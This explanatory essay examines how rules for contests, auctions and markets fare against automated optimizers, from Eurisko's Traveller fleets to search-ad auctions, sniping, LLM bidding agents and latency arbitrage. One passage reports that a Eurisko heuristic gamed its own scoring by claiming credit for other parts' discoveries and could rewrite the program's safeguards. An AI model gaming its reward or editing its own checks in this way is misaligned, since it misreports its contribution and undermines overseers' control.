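# Designing competitions, markets and regulations that hold up against automated optimizers

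## What happens when software searches for the best play under a rule?

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that converts participants' actions into outcomes and payments. Auctions, stock exchanges, prize contests, tax codes and bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws) are all examples. The rule-maker is whoever sets the rules and can change them, such as an exchange, a contest organiser or a legislature. An exploit is a way of acting that the rules reward or permit but that defeats their purpose. People have always looked for exploits by hand. Since the early 1980s they have also used automated optimizers, which are programs that search for the actions that score or pay best under a given set of rules. These include both twenty-line bidding scripts and AI agents that can read the rulebook themselves.

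In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, won a national tournament of the science-fiction war game *Traveller* with a fleet designed largely by his program Eurisko. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 Lenat won again using Eurisko.

### The 1981 fleet

In the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of warships, under more than a hundred pages of rules about armour, engines, fuel and weapons. Each ship had about 50 parameters, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. The battles required little tactical skill, so the better-designed fleet usually won.

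Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and gave the program a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. According to *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983), the program altered the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions, and proposed rules of thumb to explain why the winner had won, such as "smaller ships are better" or "more armour is better". It checked these rules against records of past battles. If several explanations survived, it built fleets that each followed one and violated the others, and pitted them against each other. It then used the surviving rules to guide the next alterations. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) puts the total at about 10,000 simulated battles.

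The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small missile launchers. Nearly every other entrant brought about twenty big ships with big guns. In a typical battle against 20 ships, the first exchange of fire left 81 ships against 15. The second left 70 against 11, the fourth left 46 against 1, and the fifth eliminated the last enemy ship. Lenat's second opponent calculated how the battle would go and resigned before any shots were fired.

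Sheer numbers did most of that work, and a real admiral might have approved. Other features depended on quirks in the text:

- A hit on the crew cut a ship's complement to the next lower power of ten, from 370 to 100, say. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit left 100 aboard and did no harm.
- Most ships carried a single laser that was useless in combat. Under the damage rules it could absorb hits.
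- In one simulated battle a lifeboat outlived its whole fleet because nothing could hit something so small and agile. Eurisko made the lifeboat a standard part of the fleet, then searched for a ship that could kill one, and included that as well.

The lifeboat decided the final. Lenat's opponent had also chosen heavy armour and few large guns, but he had no lifeboat and nothing that could hit one. Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave only the lifeboat in the line, repair everything else behind it and start the battle again, as often as he liked. The opponent checked the numbers and surrendered.

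The game's designers had also used a computer. With linear programming, a standard method for finding the best mix of quantities under fixed constraints, they had calculated that the optimal fleet was about twenty behemoths. Lenat does not explain the error. A plausible guess is that a linear model smooths over steps and thresholds, which quirks like the crew rule depend on.

Lenat credited himself with 60% of the win and Eurisko with 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. Each morning he read the night's results, threw out rules he thought wrong and rewarded those he liked. Outsiders could not check the program's contribution for decades because he kept the source code to himself. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, reports finding it in a Stanford archive in November 2023, after Lenat's death, and another enthusiast has since run it almost unchanged.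 *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* proposes testing whether ordinary published methods would have done as well. If they would, the win would suggest that the game's rules were easy to exploit more than that Eurisko was clever, though the rule-maker's problem is much the same either way.

### The 1982 rules

The organisers tried to close the loopholes Eurisko had found. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft from that February, lists fifteen points. Some games had run to 550 rounds without a result, some ships were impossible to hit, and players were buying weapons purely to soak up damage. The draft proposed limited ammunition, a dice roll that would always hit a small craft, the outright loss of any turret battery that took a hit, and an end to repairs. Lenat confirms that the organisers prohibited repairs,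 which made the unhittable ship almost worthless. They also made big guns much cheaper.

The 1982 fleet reversed the previous year's design. Most of its ships were very fast and had no armour, though it still had no large weapons. Experienced players jeered at it, as they had the year before. In the final, a ship with almost no defences led the opponent to resign before anyone fired a shot.

Part of the explanation is that the organisers had removed particular moves, but Eurisko kept what it had learned about the game in general. One of its rules of thumb was that the right choice in fleet design is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it, which was as useful under the new rules as under the old. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so before the tournament, which would have been too late for him in the first year but was not a problem in the second. He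 may have had more warning, since the surviving copy of Housman's draft comes from Lenat's own files and dates from five months earlier.

The new rules also interacted in new ways. Housman's draft would let a player abandon a damaged ship, which would then no longer count in the battle. In a comment on the same draft, a reviewer added that a fleet's agility should depend only on the ships still in its lines or out on a raid. Each clause looks sensible alone, but together they let a fleet become more agile by abandoning its damaged ships. Lenat described almost exactly this to Gladwell (2009) for the *New Yorker* article *How David Beats Goliath*. He said the 1982 rules rewarded fleet agility, so any ship that took damage sank itself and the fleet's average agility went back up. If the adopted rules followed the draft on these points, the changes meant to fix the rulebook created this exploit.

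That condition is uncertain. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a discussion among *Traveller* players, Pete looked for the 1982 rules and fleet and found neither. Lenat's account had also changed by 2009, when he told Gladwell that the 1981 ships had no defence at all. His 1983 paper gives them heavy armour, and so does the ship-by-ship listing in *Professor Lenat and EURISKO’s Winning Fleet*, a 1995 mailing-list exchange by Munn, Clark and colleagues.

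The organisers were preparing a third set of changes for 1983, but apparently did not trust it to work. They told Lenat that they would stop holding the tournament if he entered and won again, and he withdrew.

### What a rule is for and what it rewards

Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko had found "fortuitous interactions among rules" and little of use to a real navy. The crew rule, for example, was meant to represent a ship losing fighting strength as people die, but it rewarded having a crew slightly above a power of ten.

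Goodhart's law describes this problem in general terms. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed a version about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its popular wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A rule-maker picks a measure because it correlates with what they want in the behaviour they have seen so far. Once a prize depends on the measure, participants look for any behaviour that raises it, including behaviour nobody had seen when the rule-maker chose it. That new behaviour may raise the measure without producing more of what the rule-maker wants.

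Human players in 1981 mostly kept to fleets that resembled real navies, and they used common sense where the rulebook had gaps. These habits were in effect unwritten rules, but the program Eurisko worked only from the written ones.

Lenat had the same trouble as a rule-maker himself. Eurisko gave each of its rules of thumb a "worth" of up to 1,000, based partly on the discoveries it had led to. One new rule quickly climbed to 999. Lenat found that it waited for other parts of the program to produce a valuable conjecture, then added its own name to the list of discoverers. This kind of cheating was hard to prevent because the rules could rewrite any part of the program, including its safeguards. He eventually set aside a small core of code that the rules could not modify.

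### The odds of finding a loophole

Some arithmetic shows why the amount of searching matters so much. Suppose a fraction p of all the plans a participant might try would hit a loophole, and the participant tries n plans at random. Each try misses with probability 1 − p, so all n miss with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With one plan in 10,000 hitting the loophole, the chances run as follows.

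| Plans tried | Chance of finding the loophole |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

If one plan in ten thousand exploits a loophole, a person who tries a hundred plans has about a 1% chance of finding it, while a program that tries a hundred thousand will almost certainly find it. When such plans are rare, the chance of finding one depends almost entirely on the number of plans tried multiplied by the fraction that exploit the loophole. To hold the program to the same 1% chance, a rule-maker would need the loophole to be about a thousand times rarer, or roughly one plan in ten million.

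A crowd can do the same search. A thousand people trying a hundred plans each also make 100,000 tries, and one of them will probably find what the software would. The runner-up in 1981 had a fleet much like Eurisko's, only less extreme. But software gives one participant the crowd's chance of success, in private and before the contest opens.

The formula assumes blind, independent tries. Lenat thought random sampling was unlikely to succeed, because with about ten values for each of 50 parameters there are some 10^50 possible designs for a single ship. Eurisko did better because each battle shifted its search towards promising designs, which in effect raised p as it went along. The table therefore understates the rule-maker's risk from a search that learns.

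It is too harsh when each try is expensive. Eurisko could fight its battles in simulation, which Lenat listed among the conditions for any automated discovery. A bidder who can test a plan only by bidding real money will not test 100,000 of them. Rarity also gives less protection as computing gets cheaper. When Lenat applied Eurisko to chip design, about one in 500 plausible candidates was an interesting device, and he estimated that odds of one in a billion would have made the task infeasible in the 1980s. By the formula, a billion tries at those odds have a 63% chance of at least one success.

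A rule-maker can sometimes eliminate a whole class of exploits instead of making them rarer. In a strategy-proof mechanism, for example, no participant can gain by misreporting what they want, whatever the others do.

### Four assumptions that software breaks

Software can easily search for the best play, which is one of several ways it differs from the participants most rule-makers have had in mind. Rule-makers repeatedly make four assumptions about those participants, usually without writing them down.

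- Effort is costly: the work of preparing a bid, a bug report or a contest entry discourages people from sending in hundreds of poor ones, and software does that work for next to nothing.
- Reactions are slow: a trader who has offered a price expects a moment to withdraw it when news breaks, and a fast program can accept the old price within that moment.
- Identities are scarce: many rules allot one bid, one vote or one bonus to each participant on the understanding that a participant is a person, and a script can register a thousand accounts.
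- Rivals decide independently: competition is supposed to keep prices down because each seller chooses alone, and sellers whose pricing programs learn from one another's moves may settle on high prices without any agreement.

The *Traveller* organisers had trouble only with the first. Designing and testing a fleet by hand took so long that nobody had tried the unusual designs the rules allowed, and the organisers had unknowingly relied on that.

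### Legal, forbidden and disputed exploits

How a rule-maker can respond to an exploit depends on whether the rules allow it. The 101-person crew was legal, so a referee had no grounds to punish it. The remedy was to rewrite the damage table for the following year, at the risk of introducing another quirk.

When the rules already forbid an exploit, the remaining task is to detect it and enforce the ban. The tournament limited the number of pilots in a fleet and did not allow robots, but Housman reports that many players tried robot pilots to get around the limit. He proposed making the ban more specific, though someone would still have had to inspect the fleets.

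Disputed cases are harder, and Eurisko's fuel tanks were one. The 1981 conditions required a squadron capable of "jump-3", a set distance of interstellar travel. Lenat's ships met this with disposable external tanks, so they could reach the battle but had no fuel to leave it. One player in the *Eurisko and TCS* discussion argues that the referees should never have admitted the fleet, because it broke the principle of the requirement if not the letter. Another replies that the conditions contained nothing about getting home, and that organisers who disqualify an entry as unrealistic, without having announced such a test, invite accusations of bias. The second player's argument is stronger for 1981, since the game gave every ship infinite missiles. For later years, the organisers could have announced a realism test. That would have been a standard, which leaves the judgement until afterwards,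 rather than a rule, which fixes in advance what is allowed. They chose a rule, and the changes planned for 1983 eliminated the tanks.

Asking Lenat to stay away was a different remedy because it targeted the entrant rather than anything in the fleet. Lenat told Gladwell that the directors felt victories by weird computer-designed fleets were not really in the spirit of the tournament. A player on the 1995 mailing list wondered whether the directors would have barred a human who had won two years running.

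## Which auction rules survive bidding software?

Overture, the company that began auctioning search advertisements in 1997, could hardly ask troublesome bidders to stay away, as the directors of the *Traveller* tournament could with one entrant. The bidders were Overture's customers, and some of them bid through software, some of which Overture supplied.

### Overture's bidding cycles

An Overture advertiser bid a price per click for a keyword. The paid links appeared in descending order of bids, and the advertiser paid its own bid for each click, which economists call a first-price rule. Advertisers could change their bids at any time.

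Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz's *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* gives an example with two slots and three advertisers. The top slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the bottom slot gets 100. A click is worth $10 to the first advertiser, $4 to the second and $2 to the third. The third will not bid above $2, so the second bids $2.01 to guarantee a slot. The first needs to bid only $2.02 to win the top slot. The second then raises its bid to $2.03, the first to $2.04, and so on.

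The climb stops at $3.00. The second advertiser can always take the lower slot at $2.01, for a profit of 100 × ($4 − $2.01) = $199 an hour. At a price of b, the top slot earns it 200 × ($4 − b) an hour, which is $200 at $3.00 but only $198 at $3.01. So once the first advertiser has bid $3.00, the second drops to $2.01. The first then drops to $2.02, having no reason to pay more, and the climb starts again. Each climb takes a hundred one-cent changes, which few people would make by hand but a program will repeat all day.

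In *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) examined Overture's records of bids in 1,000 top keyword markets from June 2002 to June 2003. For most keywords, most of the time, the top bids followed a sawtooth pattern, rising slowly and then dropping suddenly.

The cycle puts the wrong advertiser on top about half the time. In the example, the clicks are worth $2,400 an hour in total when the first advertiser has the top slot and $1,800 when the second has it. The search engine may lose too. If the bids spend equal time at each step, it earns about $750 an hour, compared with $800 under the standard benchmark, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Under VCG, each bidder pays for the harm its presence does to the others. The first advertiser pays $600 because the second moves down a slot and loses 100 clicks worth $4 each, and the third is pushed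 off the page and loses 100 clicks worth $2 each. The second advertiser pays $200 for keeping the third out.

To estimate the real loss, Edelman and Ostrovsky treated each bidder's highest bid in a week as its true value for a click and calculated what VCG would have earned from those values. VCG would have earned over 7% more than Overture did on busy keywords, those with ten or more bidders on average, but about a third less than Overture across all keywords. They consider the busy keywords the better guide because markets were filling up, and they note that a bidder's highest bid may understate its value, which would make the VCG estimates too low. Both points are fair, but the calculation assumes that advertisers would have bid truthfully under VCG, which Overture never ran.

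The seller earns less when one advertiser has faster software than the others. Suppose the first advertiser has a fast program while the other two change their bids at most once a day. The second advertiser then gains nothing by bidding above $2.01, because the program will outbid it at once. The search engine gets at most $2.02 a click, even if the first two advertisers value clicks at far more than $10 and $4.

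### Google's second-price rule

In February 2002 Google introduced a different payment rule, now known as the generalized second-price auction, and Overture later adopted it. Advertisers still appear in order of their bids, but each pays the bid of the advertiser one place below, usually plus a cent. (Google also weighted bids by how often people clicked on each ad.) Under Overture's old rule, an advertiser paid its full bid, so it kept trimming the bid to the least that would hold its place. Google's rule charges that minimum automatically, so lowering a bid saves nothing unless the advertiser also drops to a lower place.

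Bids can therefore come to rest. Edelman and colleagues look for resting points that they call locally envy-free, where no advertiser would gain by swapping places and payments with the one directly above. In symbols, if slot i brings αᵢ clicks for a total payment of pᵢ, then an advertiser in slot i with value s per click must satisfy

αᵢs − pᵢ ≥ αᵢ₋₁s − pᵢ₋₁

In the example, bids of $10, $3 and $2 meet this condition. The second advertiser earns 100 × ($4 − $2) = $200 in its current position and would also earn 200 × ($4 − $3) = $200 at the top. Each climb under the old rule ended at this same point of indifference, but now nobody has a reason to drop back. The search engine collects $800, the same as under VCG, and the paper proves that at a locally envy-free resting point the search engine never earns less than it would under VCG.

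The rule is still not strategy-proof. Suppose the second slot gets 199 clicks instead of 100, almost as many as the top one. If everyone bids truthfully, the first advertiser pays $4 a click and earns 200 × ($10 − $4) = $1,200 an hour. If it bids $3 instead, it drops to the second slot, pays $2 a click and earns 199 × ($10 − $2) = $1,592. A program that tries different bids will quickly find that the lower bid earns more.

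Some of the churn continued. Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top advertisement for ten keywords on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes for twelve days in 2005. On both sites, the typical advertiser held the top place for only 14 minutes. On Yahoo, two websites kept displacing each other for "mesothelioma", a cancer that attracts lawyers' advertising, while one company held the top place for "car rent" throughout. The researchers could not confirm that these were the old cycles because they could not see the bids, but a business's reasons for valuing a click rarely change every 15 minutes. Yahoo also limited how often bidding software could change a bid. Edelman and Ostrovsky warn that such limits may slow honest adjustments or even make collusion easier.

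### Why truthful bidding wins a second-price auction

When only one slot is for sale, Google's rule is the ordinary second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that truthful bidding is the best strategy in this auction, whatever the other bidders do.

Suppose an item is worth $10 to a bidder. Bidding $12 instead of $10 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between the two. If that bid is $11, the bidder wins and pays $11 for something worth $10. Bidding $8 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $8 and $10. If that bid is $9, the bidder loses the auction and misses a $1 profit. In every other case, the outcome and the price are the same as under a truthful bid. So a false bid never does better than a truthful one and sometimes does worse. In the earlier formula for finding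 loopholes, the fraction p of false bids that earn more than a truthful bid is zero, so a program can try a billion of them without improving its chances of finding one.

VCG extends this guarantee to auctions of several items. Edelman and colleagues suggest that search engines still kept the generalized second-price auction because VCG is hard to explain to advertisers and brings in less money for the same bids, so revenue would fall until advertisers learned to bid higher.

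The proof assumes a single round of sealed bids in which each bidder uses one name and cares only about value minus price. Online auctions have broken all of these assumptions.

### Last-second bidding

eBay ran second-price auctions that stayed open for days. A bidder entered a maximum, and eBay's system bid on their behalf, just enough to stay ahead of the next-highest maximum. eBay advised people to enter their true maximum early and leave it. Many waited until the last seconds instead, a practice called sniping.

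Bidders had good reason to wait until the last seconds. Suppose an item is worth $100 to one bidder and $90 to a rival who has bid $40 and plans to go higher only if someone outbids them. If the first bidder bids $100 early, the rival responds by bidding up to $90, and the first bidder pays $90. If the first bidder waits until five seconds before the close, the rival has no time to respond, and the price is a little over $40. Experts had another reason to wait, because other bidders could infer from a known antiques dealer's early bid that a piece was genuine.

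Amazon's auctions at the time worked much like eBay's, but a late bid extended the auction until ten minutes had passed without another. *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Roth and Ockenfels) compares 240 auctions on each site from late 1999 and early 2000. On eBay, 89 auctions had a bid in the last minute and 29 had one in the last ten seconds. On Amazon, only one bid arrived in the last minute. Experienced bidders bid later than novices on eBay and, if anything, earlier on Amazon, which suggests they were learning what each rule rewarded.

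Most of this sniping was manual. Over 90% of the late bidders who answered a survey never used sniping software, though many kept several windows open and set their computer clocks to eBay time. But the sniping service esnipe.com was already placing over 4,200 last-second bids a day, and in September 2000 about 4.5% of its bids failed to arrive.

The two sites differed in their sellers, goods and customers as well as their rules. To isolate the effect of the ending rule, Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, randomly assigned people to auctions in a laboratory. In every version with a late stage, about 40% of bidders bid late at first. By the eighteenth auction, about 10% bid late when the auction had an automatic extension, 50% when it had a fixed close and late bids had a one-in-five chance of failing, and 80% when it had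 a fixed close and late bids always arrived. Good sniping software comes closest to that last condition, so better software probably means more sniping.

The extension produced slightly more revenue than the other versions and gave the item slightly more often to the bidder who valued it most. But among experienced bidders under a fixed close, the higher-value bidder won 98% of the time when late bids always arrived, compared with 88% when some failed. If everyone snipes and every bid arrives, the auction works like a sealed second-price auction, so bidding one's true value is again close to the best strategy.

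Sniping, or bidding in the last moments of an auction, hurts bidders who expect a chance to respond. *Is Sniping A Problem For Online Auction Markets?* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2015) found that new eBay buyers who lost to a sniper were between 4 and 18 percent less likely to return. Extending the deadline after a late bid protects these buyers by removing the advantage of speed. Proposals to trade shares in batch auctions, which execute all the orders from a short interval together at one price, have the same aim.

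### One bidder, two names

Email addresses are free, so one person can easily enter an online auction as two bidders. This doesn't help in a second-price auction for a single item, because the extra bid can only raise the price. It can be profitable in a combinatorial auction, where bidders can make offers for bundles of items.

*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example with two items for sale under VCG. Ann (names added) values each item at $7 and the pair at $14. Bob wants only the pair and values it at $12. If Ann bids under her own name, she wins both items and pays $12, the value Bob loses because of her.

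Now Ann registers a second account. One account bids $7 for the first item, the other bids $7 for the second, and each wins its item. Without the first account, Bob would have won the pair and the other bidders would have had $12 of value. With it, they have $7, the second account's bid. The first account therefore pays $12 − $7 = $5, and by the same reasoning so does the second. Ann pays $10 in total for the same two items.

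A cleverer payment formula cannot fix this. The paper proves that no combinatorial auction can both give the items to those who value them most and make truthful bidding under one name every bidder's best strategy. The same numbers show how the proof works:

1. Suppose such an auction exists. Two separate people each want one item at $7, and Bob wants the pair at $12. The two people should win. Each would still win after reporting any value just above $5, and nobody should have to pay more than they report, so neither can pay more than about $5.
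2. Ann alone values the items at $7 each. She should win both, and she cannot pay more than about $10, or she would split into two accounts and pay the amounts from step 1.
3. Carol values the items at $5.50 each, or $11 for the pair. Bob should win. But if Carol claims to value them at $7 each, she gets Ann's treatment and pays about $10 for a pair worth $11 to her. Lying pays, which contradicts the assumption.

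False names work in this example because Bob values the items more together than apart. VCG is safe from false names when items are substitutes for everyone, for instance when a seller offers identical units and each extra one is worth no more to a buyer than the last. When items are not substitutes for everyone, a rule-maker has to check identities, accept some inefficiency or tolerate some cheating.

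Auctions designed to maximize revenue can be far more vulnerable to manipulation. *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) describes one for two buyers whose values lie between 0 and 1 and are identical half the time. The higher bidder pays their full bid. Each buyer must also accept a side bet, receiving 1 from the seller if the two bids match and paying 1 if they differ. In theory, honest bidding is optimal and the seller captures the entire value of the item. Economists devised schemes like this to make a point about theory, and nobody should run one. A person with two accounts could bid zero from both, win the item for nothing and collect 2 from the seller, twice the most the item could be worth.

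Two people could arrange the same thing, and learning programs could perhaps come to coordinate this way without any agreement. *Robust Decision Making and Mechanism Design for Algorithmic Markets and Platforms*, a Berkeley dissertation, proposes a variant of VCG that keeps truthful bidding optimal with the help of a collusion detector, which is the hard part to build.

### Selling to a program that learns from experience

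Many bidding programs keep a running tally of how well each action would have paid so far and favour the best one, without reasoning about the auction's rules. Such a program can be guaranteed to do about as well over time as the best single action it could have stuck to throughout, a property called no regret.

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2018) proved in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* that a seller who knows how such a program learns can take almost everything the buyer stands to gain. In a simplified example, a seller offers 600 items, one at a time. Each is equally likely to be worth $10 or $5 to the buyer, and only the buyer knows which. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most about $3,000, either by charging $5 and selling every item or by charging $10 and selling about half.

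Instead the seller gives away the first 300 items and charges $20 for each of the rest. The program keeps one tally of the results of buying items worth $10 and another for items worth $5. After the giveaway the tallies are $3,000 and $1,500. Each round at the new price takes $10 off the first tally and $15 off the second, so the program keeps buying $10 items for all 300 remaining rounds and $5 items for the first 100 of them. On average the seller collects $4,000, and the buyer receives items worth about the same amount. The buyer's net gain is roughly zero, so it has no regret, because never buying would also have brought zero.

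A buyer who compared each price with the item's value would take the free items and leave. A rule against paying more than an item is worth would defeat this scheme, but Braverman and colleagues show that a seller facing a buyer who follows that rule can still earn more than the best fixed price would bring, by starting high and lowering the price over time. They also construct a different learning algorithm against which the seller can earn no more than the best fixed price would bring. So protection has to come from the buyer's choice of program or from rules that limit how sellers change their terms between rounds.

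### When advertisers hand over the bidding

Advertisers increasingly give bidding software a goal, such as "get as many sales as possible at an average cost of no more than $10", instead of a bid. This also undermines the second-price guarantee, because the software no longer maximises value minus price.

If two auctions would each lead to one sale and the top rival bids are $4 and $15, software that bids $10 in both wins only the first and gets one sale for $4. If it bids $16 in both, it gets two sales for $19, an average of $9.50, which is within the $10 target. The low price of the first sale offsets the high price of the second, so the software is right to bid above $10.

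*Autobidding with Constraints* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, 2019) proves that if every advertiser bids like this in auctions that would be truthful for ordinary bidders, then once the programs reach equilibrium, advertisers together get at least half the value of an ideal central allocation. This is a worst-case guarantee, so actual losses may be smaller, but losing up to half is a lot for a rule chosen for its efficiency.

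The advertiser must also decide whether to tell the software its real target. In *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023), Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth proved that an advertiser can gain by misstating its target under both first-price and second-price rules. Under the first-price rule, however, the advertiser gains nothing by doing so if the software has to scale all its bids up or down by the same factor. The first-price rule, which failed at Overture, may therefore suit a market in which the platform controls how the bidding programs behave.

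### Making the best strategy obvious

Even where truthful bidding is the best strategy, bidders have to realise it. People in laboratory second-price auctions often bid too much. They do better in an ascending clock auction, where the price rises steadily until only one bidder remains, who pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. If everyone stays in until the price reaches their value, the result is the same as in a sealed second-price auction.

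In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), Shengwu Li defines a strategy as obviously dominant if, at any point where a bidder might first depart from it, the worst result of sticking to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if truthful play is obviously dominant for every bidder.

Suppose a bidder values an item at $30. In the sealed auction, a $30 bid at worst loses and gains nothing, while a $35 bid at best wins at a price near zero and gains almost $30. The truthful bid is still the better choice, but seeing this requires comparing the two bids against each possible set of rival bids, so the sealed auction fails the test. In the clock auction, when the price is $20, staying in until $30 gains nothing at worst, which is also the most that quitting can gain. Above $30, staying in can't do better than quitting. In both cases,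 the bidder can choose correctly without considering rival bids.

*Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested whether the distinction matters to language models. Three copies of a model, each given a random value for the item from $0 to $49, bid against each other in either a sealed second-price auction or a clock auction. Some versions of the sealed-bid instructions also either explained what happens if a bid wins or loses, or asked the model to consider what its rivals thought it would do. The table shows the average gap between bid and value in dollars, where zero is truthful and a negative number means bidding too little.

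| Model | Sealed bid | Clock | Sealed, outcomes laid out | Sealed, asked about rivals' beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Gemma 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 | −2.3 | −7.4 |

The clock auctions helped every model, especially the two weakest bidders. Some large errors don't show up in these averages, because bids that are too high cancel out bids that are too low. In the sealed auctions, some bids were off by $10 to $20, but such errors almost disappeared in the clock auctions. Unlike people, the models mostly bid too little. Prompting them to think about their rivals' beliefs made three of the four bid worse, apparently because it gave them more to strategise about in a game where strategising doesn't help.

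Laying out the outcomes cut the average error by more than half. The researchers meant this text to help the models reason without giving away the answer, but it came close to giving it away by including the "key insight" that a bid decides whether the bidder wins, not what the winner pays.

A parallel test on school admissions used four students, four schools and 50 simulated markets per condition. In the standard procedure, each student submits a ranking, and honest rankings are the best strategy. The models put between 1% and 8% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. They made no errors in an obviously strategy-proof version, which mostly asked one student at a time whether a given school was their favourite among those left. That task was easy, though, because the prompt had already listed the student's preferences in order and the model only had to read off the answer. More usefully,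 adding one passage explaining that a rejection only redirects an application cut errors in the standard procedure from 4.2% to 0.2%.

### Do better agents still need simple rules?

Zhu and colleagues chose older models without built-in reasoning because stronger ones might not make the mistakes they wanted to study. They expect frontier models to master these auctions soon, since textbooks explain the best strategy. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how a current agent would bid. The case for obvious rules probably weakens as agents improve, at least for well-known formats.

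Real platforms often use rules that no textbook covers, or that resemble a famous rule but differ in important ways. Google used to credit its auction to "Nobel Prize–winning economic theory" in its advertising materials, citing Vickrey, although truthful bidding is not generally optimal under Google's rule. An agent that relied on that description and bid truthfully in the 199-click example would give up $392 an hour. If one accurate sentence about a mechanism can nearly eliminate a model's errors, a misleading one could presumably cause them, so the accuracy of a platform's description of its rules also deserves rule-makers' attention.

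Strategy-proofness becomes more valuable as agents improve. Under a first-price rule, or Google's, a bidder with better software gains at the expense of the others, so everyone has a reason to keep paying for upgrades. In a sealed second-price auction for one item, even the best software can do no better than bid what the item is worth to its owner. But strategy-proofness depends on the conditions assumed in its proof, and more capable agents are better at finding where those conditions fail. They are more likely to notice that a second account would cut Ann's bill from $12 to $10, and a clearer payment rule would not stop them from using one.

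## What can rule-makers do when the fastest machine wins?

On eBay, speed helped bidders who waited until the last seconds. On a stock exchange it helps whoever acts first, and the winning margin is now often a few millionths of a second. Latency arbitrage is profit made by acting on public information before slower traders can update their offers. Exchanges have argued about it for more than a decade. Similar races have appeared in bug bounties, in the booking of visa appointments and on blockchains, and the remedies tried there are much the same. (Fast programs can also crash a market, but that calls for different rules.)

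### One out-of-date quote

A market maker is a firm that posts standing offers to buy and sell, called quotes, and makes its money from the difference between the two prices, called the spread. Suppose five trading firms are equally fast, and one of them, the market maker, offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01. The price of a related contract then jumps in Chicago, and all five firms see at the same instant that the shares are now worth £10.06.

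1. The market maker sends a message cancelling its offer.
2. The other four firms each send an order to buy 1,000 shares at £10.01.
3. The exchange processes the five messages one at a time. Since the firms are equally fast, chance decides which comes first.
4. With probability 1/5 the cancellation comes first and nobody trades. With probability 4/5 a buy order comes first, and the market maker sells shares worth £10,060 for £10,010.

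On average, the market maker loses £40 each time this happens, and each other firm gains £10. With N firms, the market maker's chance of losing is (N − 1)/N, which rises as more firms join.

Economists had long understood how traders profit from private information, but Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim showed in 2015 that the design of modern exchanges also lets traders profit from news that everyone sees at once. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, trace this profit to exchanges treating time as infinitely divisible and handling requests one by one, two practices left over from human trading floors. People shouting across a room followed "first come, first served" only roughly, but computers apply it exactly.

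Ordinary investors end up paying. Let R be what the market maker earns from them between one jump and the next. A firm can either post quotes, which brings in R − £40, or snipe at other firms' quotes, which brings in £10. If one job paid better, firms would switch to it, so the spread settles where R is £50. In general, with N firms and a prize of L per race,

R − L(N − 1)/N = L/N, which gives R = L

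N drops out. However many equally fast firms compete, investors pay the whole prize through the spread.

The firms compete on speed instead. If this race happens 10,000 times a year, each of the five firms makes £100,000. A firm that gets a microsecond ahead wins every time and makes £500,000, so it would pay up to £400,000 a year for equipment that gives it that lead. Once the others buy the same equipment, each firm is back to £100,000 minus its cost, and investors are no better off. Real firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and rooftops next to exchanges.

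### Races on the London Stock Exchange

For years nobody could say how much latency arbitrage mattered. Michael Lewis, in his 2014 book *Flash Boys*, called the market rigged, while a lobbyist for fast traders called widespread latency arbitrage a myth. Standard market data couldn't settle the dispute because they record only messages that change the list of available quotes, so they omit attempts to trade on an old quote that arrive too late.

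The exchange itself keeps the losers' messages. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to get them from the London Stock Exchange. Aquilina and colleagues then analysed 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015, covering the 350 largest British companies. They counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, at practically the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The participants could all be trying to take the quote, or some could be trying to take it while others tried to cancel it.

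The average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races the winner's message arrived slightly later than the runner-up's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers let it through first. Races made up 22% of trading volume in these shares. Six firms won 82% of the races. They took about 80% of the quotes taken in races but supplied only 42% of them, so on balance they took quotes from other traders.

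The average race was worth about £2, and a fifth of races lost money within a second. The profits came to 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading outside races. Investors were paying a spread of just over 3 basis points, so eliminating latency arbitrage would cut that cost by about 17%. The researchers put the total profits at about £60 million a year in the UK and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

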